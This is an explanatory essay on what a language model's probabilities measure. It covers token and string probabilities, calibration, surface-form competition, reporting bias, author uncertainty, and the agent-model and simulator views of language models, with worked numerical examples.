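# What a language model's probability is a probability of

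## How a language model produces a probability, and four things it could measure

A language model is a computer program that takes a starting text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Software then picks one piece, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their answers this way.

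The numbers obey the rules of probability, since none is negative and together they add up to one, but it is harder to say what they are probabilities of. When a model gives 60% to an answer, the figure could be the frequency of a wording, a guess about what sort of person is writing, doubt about what the question means, or a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) discusses several published studies that move from one kind of probability to another without justifying the step.

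### Tokens, softmax and the chain rule

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they are words or parts of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens. "Tbilisi" might be a single token in one vocabulary and three tokens, "T", "bil" and "isi", in another.

As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes it, the network compresses the text so far into one long list of numbers and compares that list with another list stored for each token. The comparison yields one score per token, the logit, which can be any number at all. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v:

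p(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / [sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u]

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2.0 and 1.6, the formula would give them about 60% and 40%. Logits of 102.0 and 101.6 would give the same split, because only the difference between the logits matters. The total is 100% even when the model has little information for predicting the next token.

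This output is the token probability. For a whole continuation, meaning a string of tokens that could follow the prompt, the chain rule of probability multiplies the token probabilities together, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(w1, w2, ..., wn | prompt) = p(w1 | prompt) × p(w2 | prompt, w1) × ... × p(wn | prompt, w1, ..., wn−1)

Suppose "T" gets 0.70, "bil" gets 0.95 after "T", "isi" gets 0.99 after that, and the special token that ends the answer gets 0.90. The product is 0.59. Without the ending token it is 0.66, which is the total probability of all answers that begin with "Tbilisi", including "Tbilisi, I think". The 0.99 on "isi" reflects spelling more than geography, since few words begin with "Tbil". A single token's probability can therefore be a poor guide to the probability of an answer.

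### Why training favors the true distribution

A base model is trained only to predict text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, on passages from a large collection. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Take a prompt after which the text continues with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If the model reports probability q for "yes", its expected loss in bits is

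L(q) = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ (1 − q)

The loss is 1.000 at q = 0.5, 0.971 at 0.6, 1.420 at 0.9 and 2.666 at 0.99. Its slope is zero where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which is true only at q = 0.6. This loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the reported distribution is the true one.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack the property. If the penalty is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the model does best by giving "yes" all the probability. Scoring for accuracy also favors answering "yes" every time, which is right 60% of the time, while answers drawn at random in a 60/40 ratio are right only 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend base their paper on this difference between estimating a distribution and predicting a response. The two tasks require different numbers, so a model that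 is good at one should look bad at the other.

The logarithm also turns the product in the chain rule into a sum, so a model that learns to predict one token at a time is learning the distribution of whole passages too.

The "true distribution" here is a distribution of text. Aboulalaâ defines it as the relative frequency of a sequence among all passages of its length, and concludes that a high probability means the sequence is typical, not necessarily correct. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green. Wagner and Abend report the explanation that people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the color. A model could therefore match the distribution of its text perfectly and still give the wrong probability that a given banana is green.

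Most prompts appear nowhere in the training text, so there is no frequency to copy. Instead, the network applies what it learned from similar contexts. For a new prompt, "frequency" has to mean frequency in a much larger body of text that nobody has collected, which the model's probability estimates. The proper loss guarantees a good estimate only in the ideal case, with enough text and a network flexible enough to represent the answer.

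### Entropy, calibration and fine-tuning

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(sum of p log₂ p over all outcomes)

A certain outcome has an entropy of zero bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. A 99/1 split has 0.08 bits, and a 60/40 split has 0.971, almost as much as the coin flip. In the "yes" and "no" example, 0.971 bits is also the lowest average loss any model can reach, because that loss comes from the variety of the text.

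A model is calibrated at 70% confidence if 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a whole batch of answers, and a calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

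Calibration also depends on what counts as success. If a tenth of the people writing on some page would call the Earth flat, a model that gives "flat" 10% is well calibrated as a predictor of that page, but 10% is absurdly high as the probability that the Earth is flat.

Companies rarely offer a base model as a product. They first fine-tune it, which means any training after the base stage, to produce a post-trained model such as an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning on example answers keeps the cross-entropy loss but uses chosen responses instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning on rewards scores each answer, and a model maximizes its score by putting all its probability on the best-scoring one, though developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. Both kinds of fine-tuning can change what the output probabilities measure.

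### Four reasons for a 60/40 split

A model asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" might split its probability 60/40 between two continuations. The splits below are invented, and each has a different cause.

**Wording.** The two continuations, "Tbilisi" and "The capital is Tbilisi", give the same answer, so they belong to one meaning class with a probability of 100%. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. A model might assign 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, then 20% and 40% under a reworded prompt with the same information. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the "urgent" meaning stays at 60%.

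**The author.** A base model continues text that almost anyone might have written. Suppose the prompt reads like the transcript of a pub quiz in which someone asks for the capital of Georgia. The model splits its probability between "Tbilisi" and "G", an old joke about the word's capital letter, with 40% on "G". That 40% is an estimate of how likely this speaker is to be joking. Similarly, the chance that the speaker is careless would put some probability on wrong city names. A persona is what stays fixed across one speaker's text, such as traits, knowledge and aims, so the uncertainty here is about which persona is speaking.

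The probability could measure uncertainty about what the question means. Georgia is both a country in the Caucasus and a US state, so a model asked for its capital could split its probability between "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta". Each answer is correct for one reading of the question. One more word from the person asking would help the model choose in a way that more knowledge of geography wouldn't.

**The fact.** Suppose the question is plainly about the country, the author is serious and careful, and the model still splits its probability between "Tbilisi" and "Kutaisi", another Georgian city. A small model trained on little text about the Caucasus might do this. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, because more knowledge would remove it. The 60% looks much like a credence only in this case. Some facts also depend on chance, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty.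 For the next toss of a biased coin, 60/40 may be the best answer anyone could give.

### The mixture formula

A real prompt can involve all of these at once. One way to write the combination is to treat the model's output as an average over possible authors a, readings r and states of the world s:

p(text | prompt) = sum over a, r and s of p(a, r, s | prompt) × p(text | a, r, s, prompt)

The factor p(a, r, s | prompt) is the probability of one complete hypothesis about what kind of author is writing (a), how that author understood the question (r), and what the facts are (s). It is a joint probability because the three depend on each other. For example, a prompt full of Atlanta slang makes a local author more likely, which makes it more likely that the author took the question to be about the US state. Uncertainty about any of the three belongs in this factor.

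The factor p(text | a, r, s, prompt) is the probability of the exact text when a, r, s and the prompt are fixed. It covers variation in wording and any remaining randomness in the author, who may joke on some days and answer seriously on others.

To see how the sum works, suppose the facts are certain, and the author is careful with probability 0.9 and joking with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the question is about the country with probability 0.6 and the state with probability 0.4, regardless of who is writing. A careful author gives just the name 70% of the time and a short sentence otherwise. A joking author always writes "G".

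| Author and reading | Weight | "Tbilisi" | "It's Tbilisi." | "Atlanta" | "It's Atlanta." | "G" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, country | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, state | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Joking, either | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.378 | 0.162 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.100 |

The most likely continuation is "Tbilisi", at 38%, and its meaning class has 54%. Among the serious answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta split exactly 60/40. The credence that Tbilisi is the capital of the country is 100%, because the example took the facts as certain. All four percentages are correct, but someone who saw only the 38% couldn't work out the 100%. Quite different weights could have produced the same bottom row, so the mixture can't be identified from the output for one prompt.

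Wagner and Abend give a closely related formula, which sums over the possible aims of an agent with beliefs about the world. When a coin has landed out of sight and the agent has to name a side, its answers match the coin's odds only if its estimate of those odds is right and it answers by drawing at random from that estimate. An agent who wants to be right names the likelier side every time. Under their formula, even a model of speakers who know the coin's odds gives the wrong odds if those speakers are trying to be right.

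The mixture formula is a way of interpreting a model's output, not a claim about how the network computes it. We can write any model's probabilities in this form, because with a single author, a single reading and a single state of the world, the sum reduces to p(text | prompt). To show that a network computes anything like the mixture, we would need evidence from inside it, for instance that some part of the network represents the author and that altering that part changes the text as the formula predicts.

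### Three measurements

There are also three different numbers that people report as "the model's probability".

The softmax gives each token's probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation. Developers usually receive token probabilities as logarithms, commonly called "logprobs".

The answer frequency comes from asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) proposes a version of this for when token probabilities are unavailable, which is to run the system repeatedly, group the outputs by meaning, and use the share in each group. These shares are noisy, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for 100 samples and a true share of 60%. A human or machine must also judge which outputs belong together,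 and may be unsure. The notation in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) therefore gives the interpretation of an output a probability separate from that of the output.

Sampling settings also affect the probabilities. The most common setting is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. The token probability of the final answer is then conditional on the particular reasoning the model wrote, which may already have determined the answer. The answer frequency instead averages over all the reasoning the model might have produced.

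The stated probability is a figure that the model writes in its answer, such as "70%". Because the figure is text, it also has a token probability. For example, a model could write "70%" with probability 0.3. Wagner and Abend favor the stated probability for questions about the world, because a speaker who aims at accuracy has no reason to distort a probability when asked for one. They grant that current models often state badly calibrated figures. Dixon adds that a stated number may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2026 comparison of how models use words such as "likely", tests consistency by having a model turn a number into a phrase and then recover the number from the phrase. A model can fail this test because it uses only a few distinct values, or because its two translations disagree.

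Access to the three is uneven. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, can read off every token probability. Closed models run on their developers' machines, and there the token probability has become hard to get:

- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for log probabilities or custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).
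- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written to OpenAI's format, lists log probabilities as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. The interface returns one answer per request, so an answer frequency takes many requests.
- Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025, with a post by Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, that presented them as a view into the model's choices. When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, the reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

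For the newest closed models this leaves the answer frequency and the stated probability, both of which need nothing more than ordinary text output.

Since October 2026, OpenAI has also sold a service for questions with a limited set of answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Release*, sent it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals. The service returned a field named "probability" with the value 0.0. We can't tell from the field's name which measurement the value resembles, or whether it is calibrated. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, advise developers to tune the cut-off for their own task instead of assuming 0.50. They describe calibration as a further step that can make such scores more useful as confidence estimates.

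## The probability of a piece of text

Read literally, a language model's probability is the probability of a string, which is a sequence of characters such as "It is Edinburgh." If a model gives this string a probability of 20% after some prompt, the string should follow the prompt 20% of the time. But a frequency always refers to some population, here a set of texts, and the model's output doesn't identify which one.

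### Shannon's statistics and Chomsky's objection

Giving probabilities to text goes back to the 1940s. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as the output of a random process that chooses each letter or word with a probability that depends on the ones before it. Samples look more like English as the process takes more of the preceding text into account. *Series of Approximations to English*, a reposted extract, highlights the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which came from a process that chose each word based only on the previous one.

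A second paper by Shannon, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 75%, meaning that English carries about a quarter of the information per letter that random letters would. Shannon warned that such figures become erratic over paragraphs and chapters and depend more on the type of text, so a probability that holds for newspapers may not hold for novels.

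The linguist Noam Chomsky rejected the idea, writing in 1969 that "the notion 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one". In the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig takes Chomsky's main argument to be that new sentences have a past frequency of zero, yet people produce them all the time. Chomsky added that his probability of uttering a given English sentence was, on empirical grounds, indistinguishable from his probability of uttering a given Japanese one.

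Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, replied that Chomsky had left out the circumstances. Quine argued that solubility would also be a useless concept if it meant the chance that a thing dissolves, whether or not it is in water. For a language model, the prompt supplies the circumstances, and a page of Japanese makes a Japanese sentence far more likely to come next. Tiny probabilities can also differ by large factors. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If each token had a probability of 0.2 instead, the sentence would be about a million times as likely. Both probabilities are too small to measure by counting what people say, but a model can calculate them.

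Norvig answers the argument about new sentences with smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences that aren't in the data. Chomsky's example of a new sentence was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Reversing the order of the words makes it ungrammatical. Norvig reports that Pereira's 2001 statistical model assigned the grammatical version 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Norvig then trained a cruder model on books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky published the sentence, and found the grammatical version about 10,000 times as probable.

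"Useless" was therefore too strong, but Chomsky was right that probability and grammaticality are different things. In 1957 he predicted that a ranking of word sequences by probability would have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive this from a formula:

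p(string) = sum over m and g of p(m) × p(g | m) × p(string | m, g)

Here m is the message that someone wants to express, and g indicates whether they express it grammatically or make an error. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 is meant to say "He went to the store himself", and that one in 200 of those comes out as "He went to the store herself". The faulty string then has a probability of 5 in a million. If only one sentence in a million correctly says that Cordelia went to the store herself, the faulty string is about five times as likely as that sentence, but still about 200 times less likely than "He went to the store himself".

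For this reason, linguists compare minimal pairs, sentences that share a message and differ in one point of grammar. Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. In English, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time under the best of five scoring formulas. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, so the sentences are less scattered than Chomsky's phrase suggests. But no cut-off could completely separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Sentences have no maximum length, and their probabilities shrink toward zero as they get longer, so any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences.

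### Whether the training corpus fixes the population

An obvious candidate for the population is the training corpus, the text that a model learned from. The probability of a continuation would then be the share of the prompt's occurrences in the corpus that are followed by that continuation. Anyone with access to the corpus could check this share for a short, common phrase by counting.

Most prompts, though, never appear in the corpus, so the share is zero divided by zero. Norvig points out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that uses only the two previous words already needs a quadrillion probabilities. Prompts today can run to many thousands of words. A model that reproduced the corpus frequencies would also give every new sentence a probability of zero, which would make the cross-entropy loss infinite. Developers measure the loss on text kept out of training, which makes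 sense only if the corpus is a sample of something larger.

That larger population differs from the internet as a whole because developers remove spam and badly written pages, keep more of some languages than others, and give extra weight to sources they trust. Each choice changes the frequencies without any change in what people have written.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose 30 web pages continue a phrase with A, 10 continue it with B, and another 50 are copies of one of the B pages. B then appears on 60 of the 90 pages, or 67%. If the developers remove the copies, B's share falls to 25%. The first figure is correct for pages and the second for distinct texts, so somebody has to choose which to count before there is a true distribution for the model to learn.

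A model's corpus and design together seem to largely determine its probabilities, even for sentences it has never seen. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) measured how strongly 21 open models favored one sentence over another in minimal pairs. One family included versions of the same model trained from different random starting values. Agreement between two of these versions did not differ significantly from a model's agreement with itself, while models from different families agreed less. The evidence is limited, since this is a null result from a single family on short English sentences.

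For a base model, the population is the endless text that would result if people kept writing and the developers kept selecting text in the same way.

### One answer in many wordings

Even a perfect estimate of how often a string occurs differs from an estimate of how often an answer occurs, because one answer can be worded in several ways. These wordings share the same 100%, so more probability for one leaves less for the others. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition in 2021. Katz (2026) illustrates their point in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy* with "Paris" and "PARIS", which divide the probability of one answer between them. The most likely string can therefore give the wrong answer even when the right answer has more probability in total.

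Suppose a weak model gives these probabilities when asked for the capital of Scotland:

| String | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Glasgow" | Glasgow | 0.30 |
| "Edinburgh" | Edinburgh | 0.25 |
| "It is Edinburgh." | Edinburgh | 0.20 |
| "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." | Edinburgh | 0.15 |
| "It is Glasgow." | Glasgow | 0.10 |

The most probable string is "Glasgow", at 30%. Adding up the probabilities of the strings in each meaning class gives 60% for Edinburgh and 40% for Glasgow. A program that returned the most probable string would therefore answer Glasgow, although the correct answer, Edinburgh, is the more probable meaning.

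The entropy changes as well. Over the five strings it is 2.23 bits, and over the two classes it is 0.97 bits. The two are related by an exact rule:

H(strings) = H(classes) + sum over classes c of p(c) × H(wordings within c)

The last term is 1.26 bits here, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty is about phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the entropy over classes in 2023 under the name semantic entropy, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect made-up answers.

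Researchers estimate semantic entropy from repeated samples because they cannot list every string a model might produce. They put two answers in the same class if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the string probabilities in each class, or use the answer frequencies if they have no access to probabilities, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution over classes.

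Entropy estimated from only a few samples tends to be too low. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, and the estimate then leaves it out.

The boundaries of a class also depend on the purpose. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, count "Edinburgh" and the misspelling "Edinborough" as one answer if the purpose concerns meaning, but as two if it concerns the exact text. Hedged answers are even harder to classify. Wagner and Abend ask what "probably heads" should count as, since it isn't quite the same answer as "heads". Some methods avoid a forced choice by letting an answer belong partly to several classes, but they require a measure of similarity, which has to be justified.

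Grouping answers by meaning removes only the uncertainty about wording. The 40% on Glasgow could still reflect careless authors in the training text, or gaps in what the model learned about Scottish geography. If every sample were "Glasgow", the semantic entropy would be zero and the answer would still be wrong. Checking whether an answer's frequency matches its chance of being correct requires comparing answers with the facts.

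### One string in many token sequences

A model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same string can come from more than one sequence. If a vocabulary contains "Tbilisi" as a single token and also contains "T", "bil" and "isi", both routes print the same seven letters. The probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

p(string) = sum of p(t) over every token sequence t that spells the string

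A seven-letter word can be cut in six places, so there are 64 ways to split it into tokens if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. The software that prepares training text normally splits each word in one standard way, so the model learns to put nearly all the word's probability on that split. If the standard split is a single token with probability 0.600 and the other splits add up to 0.003, the usual practice of counting only the standard split gives 0.600, which is close to the full 0.603.

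Spaces cause more trouble in practice. Many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it. If a prompt already ends in a space, the usual token for the next word would add a second one, so the model has to continue from a split that was rare in training. Katz therefore matches the spaces to the way the text naturally splits into tokens, and tries several response formats as a check.

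The number of tokens also affects any per-token average. A string with a probability of 0.60 has a geometric average of 0.60 per token if it is one token long, but 0.84 if another vocabulary splits it into three, although the string is equally likely in both cases. Researchers comparing models with different vocabularies therefore need the probability of the whole string.

### What people bother to write down

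Adding up the probabilities of the wordings and token sequences that express a claim gives the probability that someone will write it. This can be far from the probability that the claim is true, because people leave out what their readers already know. Researchers call the result reporting bias. The standard example is the green bananas, from a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and that writers mention the color of 2% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. The text then contains 18 yellow bananas and 40 green ones, so 69% of the bananas with a stated color are green. In general,

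p(color c | someone states the color) = p(c) × p(stated | c) / [sum of p(c′) × p(stated | c′) over all colors c′]

A larger corpus doesn't help, because a million bananas would give the same 69%. Anyone who knew the two rates of mention could divide by them to recover the 900 and the 100. But no one can work out those rates from the text alone, since a banana without a stated color could be either color.

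Likewise, p(m) in Hu and colleagues' formula is the probability that someone expresses a message, which is not directly connected to whether the message is true. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, although the solar system has hundreds.

Wagner and Abend point out that a well-designed survey corrects for this kind of bias through sampling and weighting, but nobody collects ordinary text with that aim. Frequencies in text would match those in the world only if writers observed everything and reported it faithfully.

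Asking "What color is this banana?" doesn't recover the true figure of 90% yellow either. The answer has to name a color, but a sensible person who can't see the banana would say "yellow" every time, rather than 90% of the time. In the example, a model that answers questions would therefore give yellow a probability close to 100%, while a model that continues descriptions would give green a probability of 69%.

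### Asking about a sentence instead of measuring it

The difference between continuing a text and answering a question about it is central to a dispute over how to test language models. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways to measure the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. One is to enter "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other is to put the same words inside a question asking which word is most likely to come next, and read off the probabilities of the answers. They wrote that a model that performed the second task perfectly "should have identical probability distributions over the next word" in both cases.

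They tested six models, the largest of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview";
- judging whether a single sentence was good English;
- choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair.

Direct measurement gave the best results in almost every case, and the few exceptions the paper lists were in the two tasks about words. The two methods also agreed less when the question was less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

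Wagner and Abend reply that the two distributions should differ, because the first task is to estimate a distribution and the second is to predict a response. If "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" 85% of the time and "is" follows 15% of the time, a good completion model assigns those probabilities, while a good answering model assigns "are" nearly 100%. They therefore don't consider the gap that Hu and Levy found to be a fault in the models.

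A game that Shannon used in 1951 shows the difference between ranking letters and assigning them probabilities. People guessed the next letter of a text until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. A good player starts with the most likely letter whether its probability is 30% or 99%, so the number of attempts gives the correct letter's rank but not its probability. Shannon used the results only to set upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English.

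The reply is right about the standard of identical distributions, and it also undermines the word-prediction experiment. Hu and Levy scored that task by the log probability of the word that came next. With an 85/15 split, a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies has an average loss of 0.61 bits. A model that gives the correct answer, "are", 99% probability has an average loss of 1.01 bits, so it scores worse even though it answers the question well.

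The reply doesn't explain the results on minimal pairs, where Hu and Levy counted how often the correct sentence got more probability than the incorrect one. Changing the split from 85/15 to 100/0 leaves the same option ahead, so a model that answered perfectly would have scored at least as well as direct measurement. The models scored worse when asked, which suggests they had difficulty with the question, with the answer format or with using what they had learned.

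That difficulty has since shrunk. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on models from 2024 with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On grammar, direct measurement was still more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, but asking the model was more accurate for those with 70 billion or more. This makes sense if larger models handle the question better, since the question can be about grammar alone, while a string's probability also depends on how common its message is.

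The two methods still disagreed about which sentences were correct. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two methods were each right 85% of the time and made unrelated errors, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs and have a kappa of 0. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only about 81%. A predictor's higher confidence can't explain the disagreement, because the comparison is based only on which sentence each method picks.

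In tasks about meaning, asking a model questions can be clearly more accurate than reading its probabilities directly. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on scalar inference, the step from "some" to "not all" that listeners often make. Asking was more accurate for all but a few small models. The study defined accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a general tendency to respond "true" could account for part of the advantage.

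Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reveal its own string probabilities. If they did, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. Asking a closed model which word it would write next is therefore a poor substitute for token probabilities that the service no longer provides. Sampling many continuations of the original text would estimate those probabilities directly, if the service allows plain continuation at a temperature of 1.

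## Uncertainty about who is writing

Millions of people wrote a language model's training corpus, and they disagree about facts, make different mistakes and write for different reasons. A model that predicts the next line of an unsigned page therefore has to allow for many kinds of author. This uncertainty adds to the effects of wording and reporting bias, which would complicate the model's probabilities even if one person had written the whole corpus.

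Uncertainty about who is writing is a probability spread over the authors who could have produced the prompt, each with their own knowledge, errors and aims. If a stands for one such author,

p(answer | prompt) = sum over a of p(a | prompt) × p(answer | a, prompt)

This is the mixture formula with the facts and the reading of the question held fixed. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each author:

p(a | prompt) = p(a) × p(prompt | a) / [sum of p(b) × p(prompt | b) over all authors b]

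The more likely an author is to have written the prompt, the more that author's likely next words count in the prediction. Suppose that 70% of the people who write web pages listing capital cities know that Australia's capital is Canberra, and 30% think it is Sydney. When such a list reaches Australia, a perfect predictor of these pages would give "Sydney" a probability of 30%.

Now suppose an earlier line wrongly names Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, a mistake that 60% of the Sydney group would make but only 10% of the Canberra group. The weight of the Sydney group rises to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), which is 72%, and the probability of "Sydney" rises with it. The line about Turkey changes the prediction about Australia only because it is evidence about the author.

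These authors don't have to be real people, since a fictional detective or a typical angry reviewer can have a persona too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) points out that someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, and that predicting what they will write requires both the persona and the situation.

### Agent models and simulators

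*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that real networks sometimes infer, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also claims that these inferred states shape the continuation, much as an author's own state shapes what the author writes.

Andreas illustrated both with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed a different set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, even statements that contradicted each other. Each article had a single author and ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

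The network kept the types of author separate in its own articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A linear classifier could also identify the type of author from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, and was right 98% of the time at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

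That 98% may be close to the best possible result. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and each statement is one token, then an author who believes everything will pick all five opening statements from the same side one time in 16. Such an opening is indistinguishable from an A or B author's, which limits accuracy to about 97.9%. Under the same assumptions, an ideal predictor gives A statements a probability of 50% at the start of an article, 83% after one A statement and over 98% after five. The articles contain no evidence about which side is right, so the probability rises only because the predictor becomes more certain about the author.

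Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole about any proposition. Beliefs would exist only for the particular agents it is modeling. This follows easily for the encyclopedia, where there was nothing to learn beyond what each author believed. But real authors write about a shared world, so a network could represent a fact separately from what a given author would say about it. Whether networks do this is an empirical question.

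Evidence from real text goes back to 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. Reviewers disagree with each other, but each review is usually consistent. According to Andreas, a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative and predicted its sentiment with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews positive or negative. This is good evidence that the network inferred one of the reviewer's attitudes and used it, though liking a product is much simpler than having a set of beliefs.

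*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but don't share anyone's goals. Such a model can produce characters with any aims, and a better model can still produce less capable characters. For example, it should be better at reproducing a weak student's mistakes.

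Since base training rewards typical text, the essay adds, a false answer is the right output wherever a person would probably have given one.

janus rejects the idea that behind the characters there is an agent who wants to play roles. An agent that cared about predicting text might steer a conversation toward easily predicted text, but base training gives a model no incentive to do so, because it never samples the model's own output and scores the consequences. This argument doesn't extend to fine-tuning on rewards, which does exactly that.

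### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to see that a model can keep several possibilities open. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that last reply from the same dialogue, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Someone who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time, so the chatbot had not chosen one.

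A single game wouldn't reveal this. Suppose a model's probabilities for the object are 0.3 for a cat, 0.2 for an oak tree, 0.3 for a hammer and 0.2 for a piano. It answers "yes" to "Is it alive?" half the time, and after a "yes" it names the cat 60% of the time and the oak 40% of the time. The combination of "yes" and "cat" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A person who secretly picked an object at the start, with the same four probabilities, would also produce that combination 30% of the time. In general,

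p(answers) × p(object | answers) = p(object) × p(answers | object)

The left side describes a player who chooses the object last, and the right side describes one who chooses it first. Their finished games have identical statistics, so the only way to tell the two players apart is to go back and resample.

Resampling works as a test because the model computes its activations from the text, so they are the same each time just before the reveal. If they singled out one object, the object named would hardly vary. The test gives a clear result only when the objects do vary, which shows that the model had not settled on one. If every new sample named the cat, the model might have settled on it early, or the cat might be by far the most likely object given the earlier answers.

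Shanahan and colleagues describe what happens but don't report counts. They note as an exception that a chatbot could record its object in a monologue the user doesn't see. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can do this today, as long as the software keeps the reasoning for later turns.

In their analogy, the object stands for the character that a chatbot plays. The model maintains a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all those consistent with the conversation so far, and never commits to a single one. Each new token narrows the distribution. Their analogy leaves open whether the network represents these characters internally.

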